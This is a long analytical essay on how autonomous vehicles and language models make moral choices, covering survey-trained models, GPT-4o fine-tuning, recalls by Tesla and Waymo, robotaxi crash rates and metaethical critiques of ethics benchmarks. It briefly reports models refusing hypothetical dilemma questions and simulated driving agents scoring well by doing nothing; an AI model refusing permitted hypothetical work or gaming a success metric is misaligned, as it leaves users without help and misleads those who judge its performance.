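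Takemoto attributes the slow improvement to "fundamental computational constraints" on acquiring human-like moral intuitions. It is at least as likely that small models lose track of who dies in which case, because the scenarios are long sentences full of characters. Larger models read better, and writing out the steps helps models that read poorly more than those that read well, which is the pattern in the table. If so, part of the distance reflects reading comprehension. Some of the rest may come from developers deliberately training models not to rank people by sex or status.

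### Training one model to be selfish and another to be moral

Copying the average is not the only option. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o to follow utility functions from economics, and then gave them questions about cars. The selfish version maximises its own expected payoff. The moral version maximises:

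(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player acted the same way

The second term is a rough form of Kant's idea that people should act as they would want everyone to act. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5.

The training examples came from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose two players each get 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. If the other player cooperates one time in three, cooperating earns 49.7 points on average and defecting earns 55.3, so the selfish version defects. The moral version averages each of these figures with what a player would get if both made the same choice, which gives 65.3 for cooperating and 46.7 for defecting, so it cooperates. Each version learned from 400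 worked examples, none of which mentioned a vehicle, based on a variant of the game where one player moves first.

Lu and colleagues then asked each version questions from the surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan 200 times. The models often refused to answer, so the researchers had to add a note that the study was hypothetical. Both versions and the original GPT-4o always called swerving the moral choice when it would kill one passenger but save ten pedestrians, compared with 74 to 79 percent of people. The models' answers differed more when they were asked to rate their willingness to buy different cars, on a scale up to 100, if swerving would kill the passengers but save 20 pedestrians.

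| Question | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is saving more lives appropriate? (family member aboard) | 96 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Would you buy a car that saves more lives? (family member) | 66 | 20 | 66 | 27 |
| The same (coworker aboard) | 71 | 88 | 67 | 37 |
| Would you buy a car that protects its passengers? (family member) | 14 | 0 | 7 | 46 |
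| The same (coworker aboard) | 21 | 1 | 2 | 41 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the training produced stable, interpretable preferences that carry over to new situations. The selfish version reported much less willingness to buy the self-sacrificing car when a family member was aboard. But it also reported no interest in the car that would protect them both, which is hard to reconcile with self-interest. Its average of 20 is also misleading, because the reported spread is exactly what would result if it answered 100 in one session out of five and 0 in the others. The moral version answered the family question about the self-sacrificing car just as the original model did. So the training changed the answers, but only partly in the direction the utility functions predict.

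### The same dilemma in other words

A verdict that changes with the wording is a poor basis for deciding who gets hurt. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Sachdeva, 2026) tested models on reworded versions of 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Superficial edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, about the same as the rate when the models were given identical text again (4 to 13 percent). Telling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent, although the facts stayed the same.

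The order in which options are listed can also affect verdicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), listing the two options in reverse changed 14.3 percent of one model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas. Reinforcement learning, in which the model scored its own moral arguments, reduced this to 6.6 percent. However, the trained model went along with the user's framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5 percent of the time, up from 5.2), which testing only for order would not have revealed.

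People are inconsistent too, as the repeated kidney questions showed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) leaves open whether wording and order affect models more than people. But a quirk of wording would affect every car that used the same model. Takemoto's scenarios, adapted from the website's descriptions, describe pedestrians who cross on red as "flouting the law". Plainer words might have produced a weaker preference for law-abiding pedestrians.

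Changing the language of the prompt seems to matter less than one might expect. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models in over 100 languages. Most did not match human preferences closely, but they matched them about equally well in widely used and rarer languages. A model could still give different verdicts in different languages, since its preferences can differ from human ones by the same amount in different ways.

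Vision-language models can judge a dilemma differently when they see it as an image. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented the same dilemmas as text, as images, and as captions that the model wrote from the images. With text, Llama 3.2 chose to kill ten people to save one about 10 percent of the time, and to kill one to save ten 60 percent of the time. With images, it chose the sacrifice 30 to 35 percent of the time, regardless of how many people would die or be saved. The models could read the words in the images, and captions gave nearly the same results as text, so missing information does not explain the difference. For a car with cameras, this suggests having the model describe the scene in words before it decides, though there may not be time for this before a crash.

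*Act or Escalate?* (2026) let six newer models hand Moral Machine dilemmas to a human instead of acting, and all six did so at least 68 percent of the time. Qwen3.5-397B reached about 70 percent accuracy in its predictions and handed over more than 90 percent of the dilemmas. Such caution is sensible in an office, but in a car with failed brakes there is nobody to hand over to, so the manufacturer would still have to choose what happens by default.

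### Language models at the wheel

Researchers have also let language models drive, so far mostly in simulation. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, tried to give such a model an ethical outlook. They drew ten principles, such as benevolence and propriety, from 131 Confucian classics and attached them to 135 example traffic scenes. At each step, their program finds the three stored scenes most like the current one and adds them to the prompt. The model then chooses whether to speed up, slow down, change lane left, change lane right, or carry on.

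The system completed 93 percent of runs without a collision in the lightest traffic, 8 percentage points more than the best alternative, and 72 percent in the heaviest, 25 points more. But it drove less efficiently. The author who checked the examples for Confucian meaning also checked them for ordinary safe driving, so the gain may owe as much to good examples as to benevolence. The system is also far from ready for public roads, since it crashed in 28 percent of the short simulated runs in the heaviest traffic.

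A timid driver can also score well on collision rate. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), agents run by a language model alone often avoided crashes by slowing down or doing nothing, which the simulator did not penalize. The fastest configuration had the lowest success rate.

Response time is another obstacle. The TUM planner is meant to choose a new trajectory ten times a second. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) queried its models once a second in a merging task, partly to limit computing costs, and the simulated cars followed the latest plan between queries. At motorway speed, a car travels about 30 metres each second.

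*SACA* (2025) gives the language model a narrower job that is closer to a crash dilemma. The model weighs legal and ethical considerations when it picks from a library of avoidance strategies, such as full emergency braking. It later evaluates the outcomes itself and stores them as cases for future use. Nothing in that loop would correct the model's moral judgement if it were skewed.

None of these studies checks whether a model's answers to crash dilemmas predict how it drives. A model could give answers that favor pedestrians and still pass them too closely, because driving also requires working out who might be killed, which the dilemmas specify in advance.

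### Whether it is good to resemble the average

Takemoto's 2026 study treats a smaller distance as better moral judgement. But the human average includes preferences for women, the physically fit and people of high status, and a model can reach a distance of zero only by copying them. The 2023 study warns that a marked preference for women conflicts with norms of equal treatment. A model that followed the German commission's rule against weighing personal features would give age no weight. Its distance would then be at least 0.49, the size of the human effect of age, even if it matched people on everything else. Ignoring sex, fitness and status would increase the distance further, so the measure cannot distinguish a principled refusal to weigh personal features from a mistake.

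Comparing a model's choices with people's still has some uses. The comparison revealed PaLM 2's tendency to save fewer people, which turned out to involve miscounting. Manufacturers can also use people's preferences to anticipate public anger, as the website's designers argued. Both uses work better with the nine effects listed separately. A tester could then count any effect of sex or social status as a fault, whatever people prefer, and investigate large gaps between the model and people on the other factors.

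*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) reports that some newer benchmarks test whether a model reproduces the spread of human opinion instead of a single answer. This represents minority views, such as the view that age should not count. But a car can only do one thing in a crash. If it picked an answer at random, weighted by how many people hold it, it would be running the lottery described earlier and would sometimes act on a prejudiced answer.

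## What commercial robotaxis learn from ordinary driving

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a vision-language model in its cars, but only for advice. For example, the model can suggest turning around when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. Other trained models do the driving because vision-language models are too slow to control a car, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

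### How Waymo trains its software

Waymo adapts one large model to three jobs. The Driver chooses trajectories, the Simulator generates traffic, and the Critic grades the driving. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving. Its cars have since covered far more miles without a human driver, and Waymo now trains on those trips too.

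If the Driver copied the trips unchanged, it would repeat their mistakes. The Critic therefore picks out moments of poor driving, Waymo generates a better alternative for each, and the Driver trains on the alternatives. Waymo tests the retrained Driver in simulation and releases it if a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. The Driver also learns by reinforcement learning in simulation, as EthicAR did. The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour.

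The simulated practice covers billions of miles. In one example, a car evades a vehicle driving the wrong way (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's simulated road users react to the car, unlike the fixed traffic in the TUM tests. But if simulated cyclists never wobbled, the Driver could learn to pass real ones too closely. Waabi, another developer, scores its own simulator at 99.7 percent for realism. Other companies do not share similar measurements, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026).

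Waymo's robotaxis still use some written rules. A separate system in the car checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break them. This system is itself based on AI, so even if the rules are written down, trained software may decide whether they apply. An executive told Axios that relying on a single end-to-end model is risky because even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo's researchers have built such a model, EMMA, which turns camera video and a written route into a path (Hwang, 2025, *Waymo's EMMA*).

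Neither of Waymo's accounts describes a module for crash dilemmas or a ranking of whom to protect, and the recall reports discussed below do not mention one at Waymo or Tesla. Either company could have one without publishing it. But a car trained this way can act in a crash without one, because it will follow whichever trajectory its trained model selects.

### Moral choices under other names

The Critic grades safety, obedience to traffic law, smoothness and comfort. Someone has to decide how much weight each gets. Waymo does not publish its weights, but the TUM planner's are public.

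If the Driver passes a cyclist at arm's length without braking or touching her, the pass scores well on smoothness. Whether it is legal depends on the state. The safety grade depends on whether the Critic penalises narrow gaps or only likely collisions. The evaluation ignores the cyclist's fright unless someone has added it as a criterion. Waymo uses feedback from riders and communities, so she could complain, but a passenger who dislikes waiting behind bicycles can also complain, and probably more easily.

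A car that always yields may hold up a bus full of people, while one that edges forward makes others yield to it. Drivers settle this partly by habit, and some of their habits are illegal, so engineers who train a model on recordings of human driving have to filter those habits out or accept them. As Waymo relies less on such recordings, the people who design the Critic, rather than ordinary drivers, increasingly decide which habits to keep.

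### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" feature to some users of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that a human had to supervise. The feature let the car commit a common human offence by driving at up to 5.6 miles per hour, without stopping, through a junction where every road has a stop sign.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), from the US road safety regulator, lists seven conditions that all had to hold for the car to go through a junction without stopping completely. The user had to turn the feature on, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 miles per hour. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility had to be good, and no road at the junction could have a speed limit above 30 miles per hour.

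Since Tesla had designed the behaviour, nobody needed to track down a fault. The company met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature and decided to disable it the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, which received the change over the air. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The feature may not be harmless, even though plenty of careful drivers do the same at an empty junction, because a full stop also protects people whom the driver has not noticed. Requiring that the software detect no pedestrians does not protect a pedestrian it has missed.

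The regulator could easily object to the rolling-stop feature because it was a list of conditions that could be turned off. Tesla has since replaced much of its handwritten code with a trained model. If such a model learned rolling stops from human drivers, engineers would have no list to delete and would have to remove the examples from the training data, penalise the behaviour in training, or block it with a separate check.

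### The car that tried not to hold up the bus

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation because of a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar earlier incidents were likely.

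In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why some of its cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on. Its software includes features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, the software in some stopped cars calculated that they were in the school bus's way and moved them to clear the road.

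Engineers had therefore designed the courteous behaviour but not its result. Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method was learned, but it probably was, since the company says it uses trained models to predict other road users' behaviour.

According to Waymo, the first known event also happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued. The company found it through its monitoring. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such cases and identified the cause. Between 5 and 17 November they updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions.

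On 2 December the company's safety board decided to issue a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Every car already had the new software, so the recall put the fault on the public record without changing the vehicles further.

Staying out of a bus's way and waiting for children to cross are both considerate, but the software ranked them in the wrong order. Surveys about whom a car should kill would not have revealed this error. It is also unclear why the checking system let the cars proceed. It may not have covered this law at the time, or it may have relied on the same mistaken prediction.

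### More buses after the fix

Violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first car to stop for a school bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other cars passed the bus before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus, and so did the car behind it.

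The software correctly stopped the car, but a human then gave it the wrong answer. Copying the surrounding traffic would not have helped, because the car would have passed the bus sooner. Based on the facts published so far, the priority that Waymo corrected in November was unrelated to this failure.

Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by the time of the recall, five of them after Waymo sent a letter on 5 November reassuring the district about its software updates (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have received the update. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would.

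On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said most of the incidents happened after November 2025 (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools closed for the summer during that period, and a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited.

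### Cones and floodwater

A recall in summer 2026 resembles the school-bus case. In April, Waymo's cars drove past signs closing motorway ramps in Phoenix and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have either failed to recognise the zone or "inappropriately" prioritised avoiding other motorway hazards.

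Waymo restricted motorway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them a higher priority, and slows the car when it may be in one. In both recalls, the software had ranked a sensible precaution above a more important one. The people at risk differed, because a motorway construction zone endangers workers and the car's own passengers.

NHTSA (2026) also records a May recall of Waymo cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping. The agency treats all of these as safety defects. The files describe none of them as an ethical matter, although each concerns how much risk a car may take to keep moving.

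### How often robotaxis crash

The most useful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint funded by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. During the years it covers, companies had to report even trivial contact between a driverless car and anything else, whereas people leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

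From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, not counting motorways, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The researchers had to judge each report from a short, often vague description. Their figures for human drivers also cover whole urban areas, while Waymo served only parts of them.

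Waymo publishes newer figures, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and counts crashes regardless of fault. To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, it weights local crash rates by where its cars drive and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. The table shows some of the injury crashes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
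|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo reports an 82 percent reduction for all injury crashes combined, almost the same as Teoh and colleagues found by a different method. The company describes its approach in peer-reviewed papers and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The overall result therefore looks solid for Waymo in the cities it serves. Other companies release few or no mileage figures, so nobody can calculate their rates this way.

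The evidence about cyclists is weaker. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had about 2.5, which is far too few to show a difference. Waymo's results, based on a larger count, look much better, but they rely on an estimate that human drivers have about 0.24 injury crashes with cyclists per million miles. That is nearly five times the rate of police-reported crashes in the Teoh study. Dense city streets and unreported crashes may explain much of the gap, but the 86 percent figure depends heavily on the adjustments for them.

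There is also no reliable comparison of deaths. Human drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, so a record of zero fatal crashes means little. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to make this comparison.

### Who bears the remaining risk

Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are involved in about 13 percent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 20 percent of those expected from human drivers. These figures do not show the pattern Awad and colleagues imagined, in which a program prevents most passenger deaths but hardly any cyclist deaths.

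Waymo's cars have reduced risk less for people in other cars than for those inside the Waymo, so people in other cars bear a larger share of the remaining risk. In crashes where any airbag opens, a human driver's own airbags open about two thirds of the time, while a Waymo's open about one time in six. Crashes in which airbags open only in another vehicle are still less frequent with Waymo, at roughly 0.24 per million miles compared with 0.55 for human drivers.

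This may be fair if the other drivers cause most of those crashes. Of Waymo's 79 airbag crashes, 34 were rear-end crashes, in which the Waymo is seldom the vehicle behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the crashes of all US operators with a national sample of police reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas human drivers did both equally often.

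However, a car that brakes abruptly can help cause such a crash. Jang's data show no sign of this, but they include little about the seconds before impact, and the operators write the descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to read these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the driverless vehicle did the hitting, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven, apparently because it followed the operator's wording.

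Empty cars also affect the comparison. About half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Fewer injuries benefit the public, unless empty robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel the benefit, but this part of the difference does not come from better driving. The federal reports also give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt.

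### What a low crash rate leaves out

None of the school-bus violations that led to the recall caused a collision, so they do not appear in any crash rate. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer also cited a record of 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). The violations are compatible with that record because most illegal passes hurt nobody, but a child crossing the road is still entitled to have the cars wait.

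Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, writes that crash averages also miss blocked bicycle lanes and obstructed emergency crews. He wants companies to state in plain language what their cars will do in such situations. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues by contrast that insisting on flawless machines leads to more deaths. During a power cut in San Francisco, the news showed Waymos stuck at dark junctions, though none crashed, while about 115 people die in crashes with human drivers on an average day in the United States. The two positions are compatible, since a regulator can allow robotaxis to expand because they injure fewer people and still require them to wait for school buses.

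The choice of human benchmark matters too. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". The benchmark also matters when a single crash is investigated. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo compared its car with a fully attentive human driver, who it said would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, and said its car was going much more slowly at impact (Education Week (2026)).

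That is a better standard than the average driver, but it mainly tests how quickly the car reacted once the child appeared. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" beforehand, given that it was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. A careful driver might already have slowed down enough to avoid the collision.

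## What the designs treat as an ethical question, and what their tests measure

The seven designs take their moral judgements from very different people, and their makers count different things as success.

| Design | Where the moral judgement comes from | Who chose the features | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting system | 1.3 million website visitors | The website's designers | Choosing the same winner as a count of the modelled votes |
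| Bayesian model | One person's answers and those of a group | The researchers | Predicting the person's other answers |
| Kidney and food allocation | Online workers (kidneys); people involved in the charity (food) | The researchers, with online workers' suggestions for the kidneys | Breaking ties by learned priorities (kidneys); predicting participants' choices and sharing food more evenly (food) |
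| Risk-based planner | Principles the engineers picked, weighted by a survey | The engineers | Less expected injury in simulation |
| Agents trained by reward | Handwritten formulas, or two raters | The researchers | Lower calculated risk, or agreement with a written rule |
| Language models | Writers of the training text and people who rated answers | Nobody directly, though whoever writes a dilemma decides what to mention | Resembling the website's visitors |
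| Robotaxis | Recorded trips and the company's grading of them | Mostly the training process | Fewer crashes than human drivers |

All the designers start by asking what the machine ought to do, then replace that question with one they can answer using data or a formula. The voting system works out what the population would choose, and the Bayesian model works out what one person would choose. The planner looks for the path with the least weighted risk. A reward-trained agent learns what its formula or its raters reward. A robotaxi learns how cars drive on the trips its maker grades as good.

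Some of these replacements are closer to the original question than others. Serious injury is bad whatever the public thinks, so a planner that halves expected injuries is an improvement even if its survey was poor. A model that predicts votes perfectly captures only the voters' judgments, which may be wrong.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how they ought to be. An "ought", Hume objected, needs a reason of its own. A designer who relies on votes alone makes the same jump:

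- Most people would have the car swerve.
- Therefore, the car ought to swerve.

Anyone can accept the first line and reject the second without contradicting themselves, and this would be true however many people voted. It is true even though the Moral Machine asked what the car *should* do, because "most visitors think the car should swerve" is still a fact about the visitors' opinions.

Adding the premise that a car ought to do whatever most people would choose makes the argument valid. But no survey can establish that premise, because it is itself a claim about what ought to be done. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) rejects a more general version, that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values we observe in people. It points out that most people cheat a little and that whole societies have condoned slavery.

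Hume's point applies to handwritten rules as well as to learning. An engineer who writes "never cross a solid line" also needs a reason why the car ought to obey. Every design in the table depends on a premise of this kind, but some makers state theirs more openly than others. Geisslinger says which sum of risks the planner minimises and argues for each part. Waymo's premise is that a car ought to drive in the way its Critic grades highly, and outsiders cannot assess that premise without knowing the weights.

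G. E. Moore made a related argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "right" simply meant "what most people prefer", asking whether something most people prefer is right would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But someone who knows that the Moral Machine's visitors mildly preferred to save women over men can still sensibly ask whether a car should do so. Moore concluded that goodness is not the same thing as any natural property, such as being pleasant or desired.

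Many philosophers think this conclusion goes too far. Before chemists analysed water, people could sensibly ask whether it was made of hydrogen and oxygen, even though it was. An open question shows that two expressions differ in meaning, but they might still refer to the same thing. Moore's argument therefore does not rule out a theory that rightness consists in some kind of agreement between people, but it does show that such a theory needs a defence, because nobody can make it true by defining the word "right".

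### A score that is not a moral utility

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker apply Hume's argument to the Bayesian model of the Moral Machine data. They see no fallacy in using the model to summarize what a culture prefers, but they do see one in basing a car's decisions on it and then calling the car moral.

The word "utility" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. For utilitarian philosophers such as Jeremy Bentham, utility is something valuable in itself, such as happiness, and the right act produces the most of it. In a preference model, utility is a score that rises when people choose an option more often, and they may choose it out of sympathy, habit or prejudice. If visitors save executives more often than criminals, the model gives executives a higher utility, even though nobody has measured anyone's happiness.

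The paper on the Bayesian model mentions Bentham before introducing its utilities, and it describes the voting system as ensuring "global utility maximization", which would be a large moral claim if "utility" had Bentham's sense. Noothigattu and colleagues say only that their voting system can make "credible" decisions, as Kim, Donaldson and Hooker acknowledge.

Designers often avoid the worst results of copying people by selecting what the machine copies. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker compare two machines that learned by imitation. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist remarks. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, which worked well because these pedestrians were considerate. If it had watched people on a crowded New York pavement, it might have learned to jostle. Whoever chooses considerate pedestrians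 for the wheelchair to copy has already applied an ethical principle, and the wheelchair's behaviour depends on that choice. Waymo similarly replaces poorly graded moments of driving before training.

The Moral Machine's designers were also selective, since the website never asked visitors to choose between people of different races. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker object that this makes the results inaccurate as a description of a culture without making them ethically sound. The omission still seems right for a system that will act. Their stronger objection is that the designers relied on a principle, roughly that race must not count, but never tested the other features against it. The same principle might well have excluded sex and social status.

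### What a score on a dilemma measures

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects more narrowly to using dilemmas to check whether a machine is ethical. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of examples and a way of scoring a program's answers. If the program has to identify which photographs show a cyclist, each answer is factually right or wrong, and the score measures how often the program is right. If the examples are crash dilemmas and the program's answers are compared with survey responses, the score measures how closely the program agrees with the respondents. LaCroix accepts that this agreement is worth knowing about but denies that it is a measure of ethics.

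LaCroix also thinks that researchers have misunderstood what dilemmas are for. Philippa Foot invented the runaway tram to examine abortion. She wanted to know why it can seem permissible to do something that will foreseeably cause a death, and readers were less likely to have fixed opinions about trams. If readers have certain intuitions about such cases, comparing the cases explains those intuitions, but it doesn't show which answers are correct. LaCroix writes that moral dilemmas "have no right answer by design", so it is a category mistake to use them as an answer key.

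That claim is too strong. A question can be hard and still have an answer, and in the same passage LaCroix makes the weaker claim that a dilemma poses a problem that is "inherently difficult, by design". Many of the Moral Machine's scenarios are not even difficult. Few ethicists would hesitate to save a pregnant woman over a cat, yet one of the formulas that Agrawal and colleagues fitted predicted that most people would save the cat. An easy case can therefore expose a bad program, but testers have no agreed answers to the hard cases, so no number of them can show that a program is good.

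LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, go further and argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. A benchmark needs a ground truth, so anyone who builds one for ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that we can discover them. Many philosophers reject moral realism, the view that such facts exist. Emotivists think that "murder is wrong" expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false. Error theorists think that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts and always fail, because no such facts exist. LaCroix and Luccioni do not take sides, but they say that researchers should not assume an answer to a question that experts still dispute.

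They add that a benchmark would be impossible even if realism were true, because the world contains too many rare situations for any set of examples to cover. But pedestrian detectors also meet rare situations. In Arizona in 2018, a test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle after its software had repeatedly changed how it classified her. Benchmarks for pedestrian detection are still useful, although rare situations are a reason not to treat a good score as proof that a detector is safe. The same caution applies to benchmarks in any subject, including ethics.

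LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because values obviously belong to somebody. Takemoto would then have to describe a smaller distance as greater similarity to the people who visited one website, rather than as better moral judgement. The numbers would stay the same, but readers would be less likely to assume that a smaller distance is better.

LaCroix worries that a car will come to count as "ethical" because it does well on a set of trolley-style problems. The label matters more when a company can advertise it, because buyers trust a product more if they think it is ethical. But people in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys preferred to buy a car that protected its passengers, so a manufacturer would have reasons to want the label and also to build a car that doesn't deserve it.

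### The case for asking people anyway

The best-known defence of learning from votes is that ethicists have no agreed principles to offer instead. Noothigattu and colleagues borrow a phrase from earlier work on fairness in machine learning, according to which we must use an approximation "as agreed upon by society" when no true principles are available. A car has to behave in some way in a crash, and an engineer's opinion will determine how if the public has no influence.

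This can be a claim about who has the authority to decide rather than about which answer is true. We accept that people who live under a tax should have a say in it, even though we do not usually think an election reveals the best rate. Perhaps people who share the road with autonomous vehicles should have a say in how they drive. On this reading, the defence does not jump from "is" to "ought", because it states its normative premise openly, and the premise is attractive.

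It does, however, require something like a fair election. The Moral Machine's visitors were self-selected, and they did not know that they were setting a policy. The website was built to study how people make such decisions, and the idea of using the same data to automate them came later. Visitors may have treated it as a game and answered differently than they would have in a referendum.

Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason to expect the crowd's answer to be right as well as legitimate. They respond to the worry that a machine trained on human judgements can never be morally better than humans. If each person makes different mistakes, these may cancel out, and the combined judgement could be better than any individual's.

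In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how the size of a group affects the chance that its majority is right. If a dilemma has a right answer and each of 101 voters independently has a 60 percent chance of finding it, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If the question describes one group of pedestrians in a slanted way that lowers each voter's chance to 45 percent, the majority will be right only about 16 percent of the time. With 10,001 such voters, it will practically never be right. A large crowd magnifies whatever tendency its members share, including a shared response to slanted wording.

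Conitzer and colleagues, who know about wording effects, distinguish between systems meant to mirror human judgement and systems meant to judge coherently. Only the first kind should change its answer when people change theirs in response to wording alone. Nearly all the tests of preference models reward mirroring. If a program gave the same verdict under two descriptions of a case and people did not, the tests would count its consistency as a mistake. Conitzer and colleagues also hope that a program will sometimes disagree with the examples it learned from, as a thoughtful student might, but an accuracy score does not distinguish thoughtful disagreement from error.

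They also suggest that learning could uncover general principles that people follow without being aware of them, and that we could use these to improve our intuitions. Agrawal and colleagues found such patterns. For example, visitors favored people over animals less strongly when the person was a criminal. This finding describes how the visitors judged, and many of them might be embarrassed by it, so someone still has to decide which patterns are principles and which are faults.

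The Moral Machine's designers make the most modest defence. They want surveys to inform the experts who set policy, and say that the experts might use public preferences to break a tie when they cannot agree. The survey results contain no "ought", so Hume's argument does not apply to them. Breaking ties by public preference does need a normative premise, but a mild one, since the experts would already have found both options defensible. The voting system goes well beyond informing experts or breaking their ties, because it would choose the outcome itself whenever the law did not settle it.

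### If agreement makes things right

Hume's argument depends on a distinction between moral truth and facts about people's attitudes. Relativists deny this distinction. They hold that an act is right or wrong only by the standards of some society or group, so a good survey of Germans is direct evidence about what is right in Germany. Conitzer and colleagues describe programming a machine with the values of one individual or group as "a type of moral relativism".

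Relativism would justify the voting system, but it would make a society's first opponents of slavery wrong by definition, because the standards around them permitted slavery. It is also hard to say whose standards apply to a car that learned from visitors in 233 countries and territories and drives in one of them.

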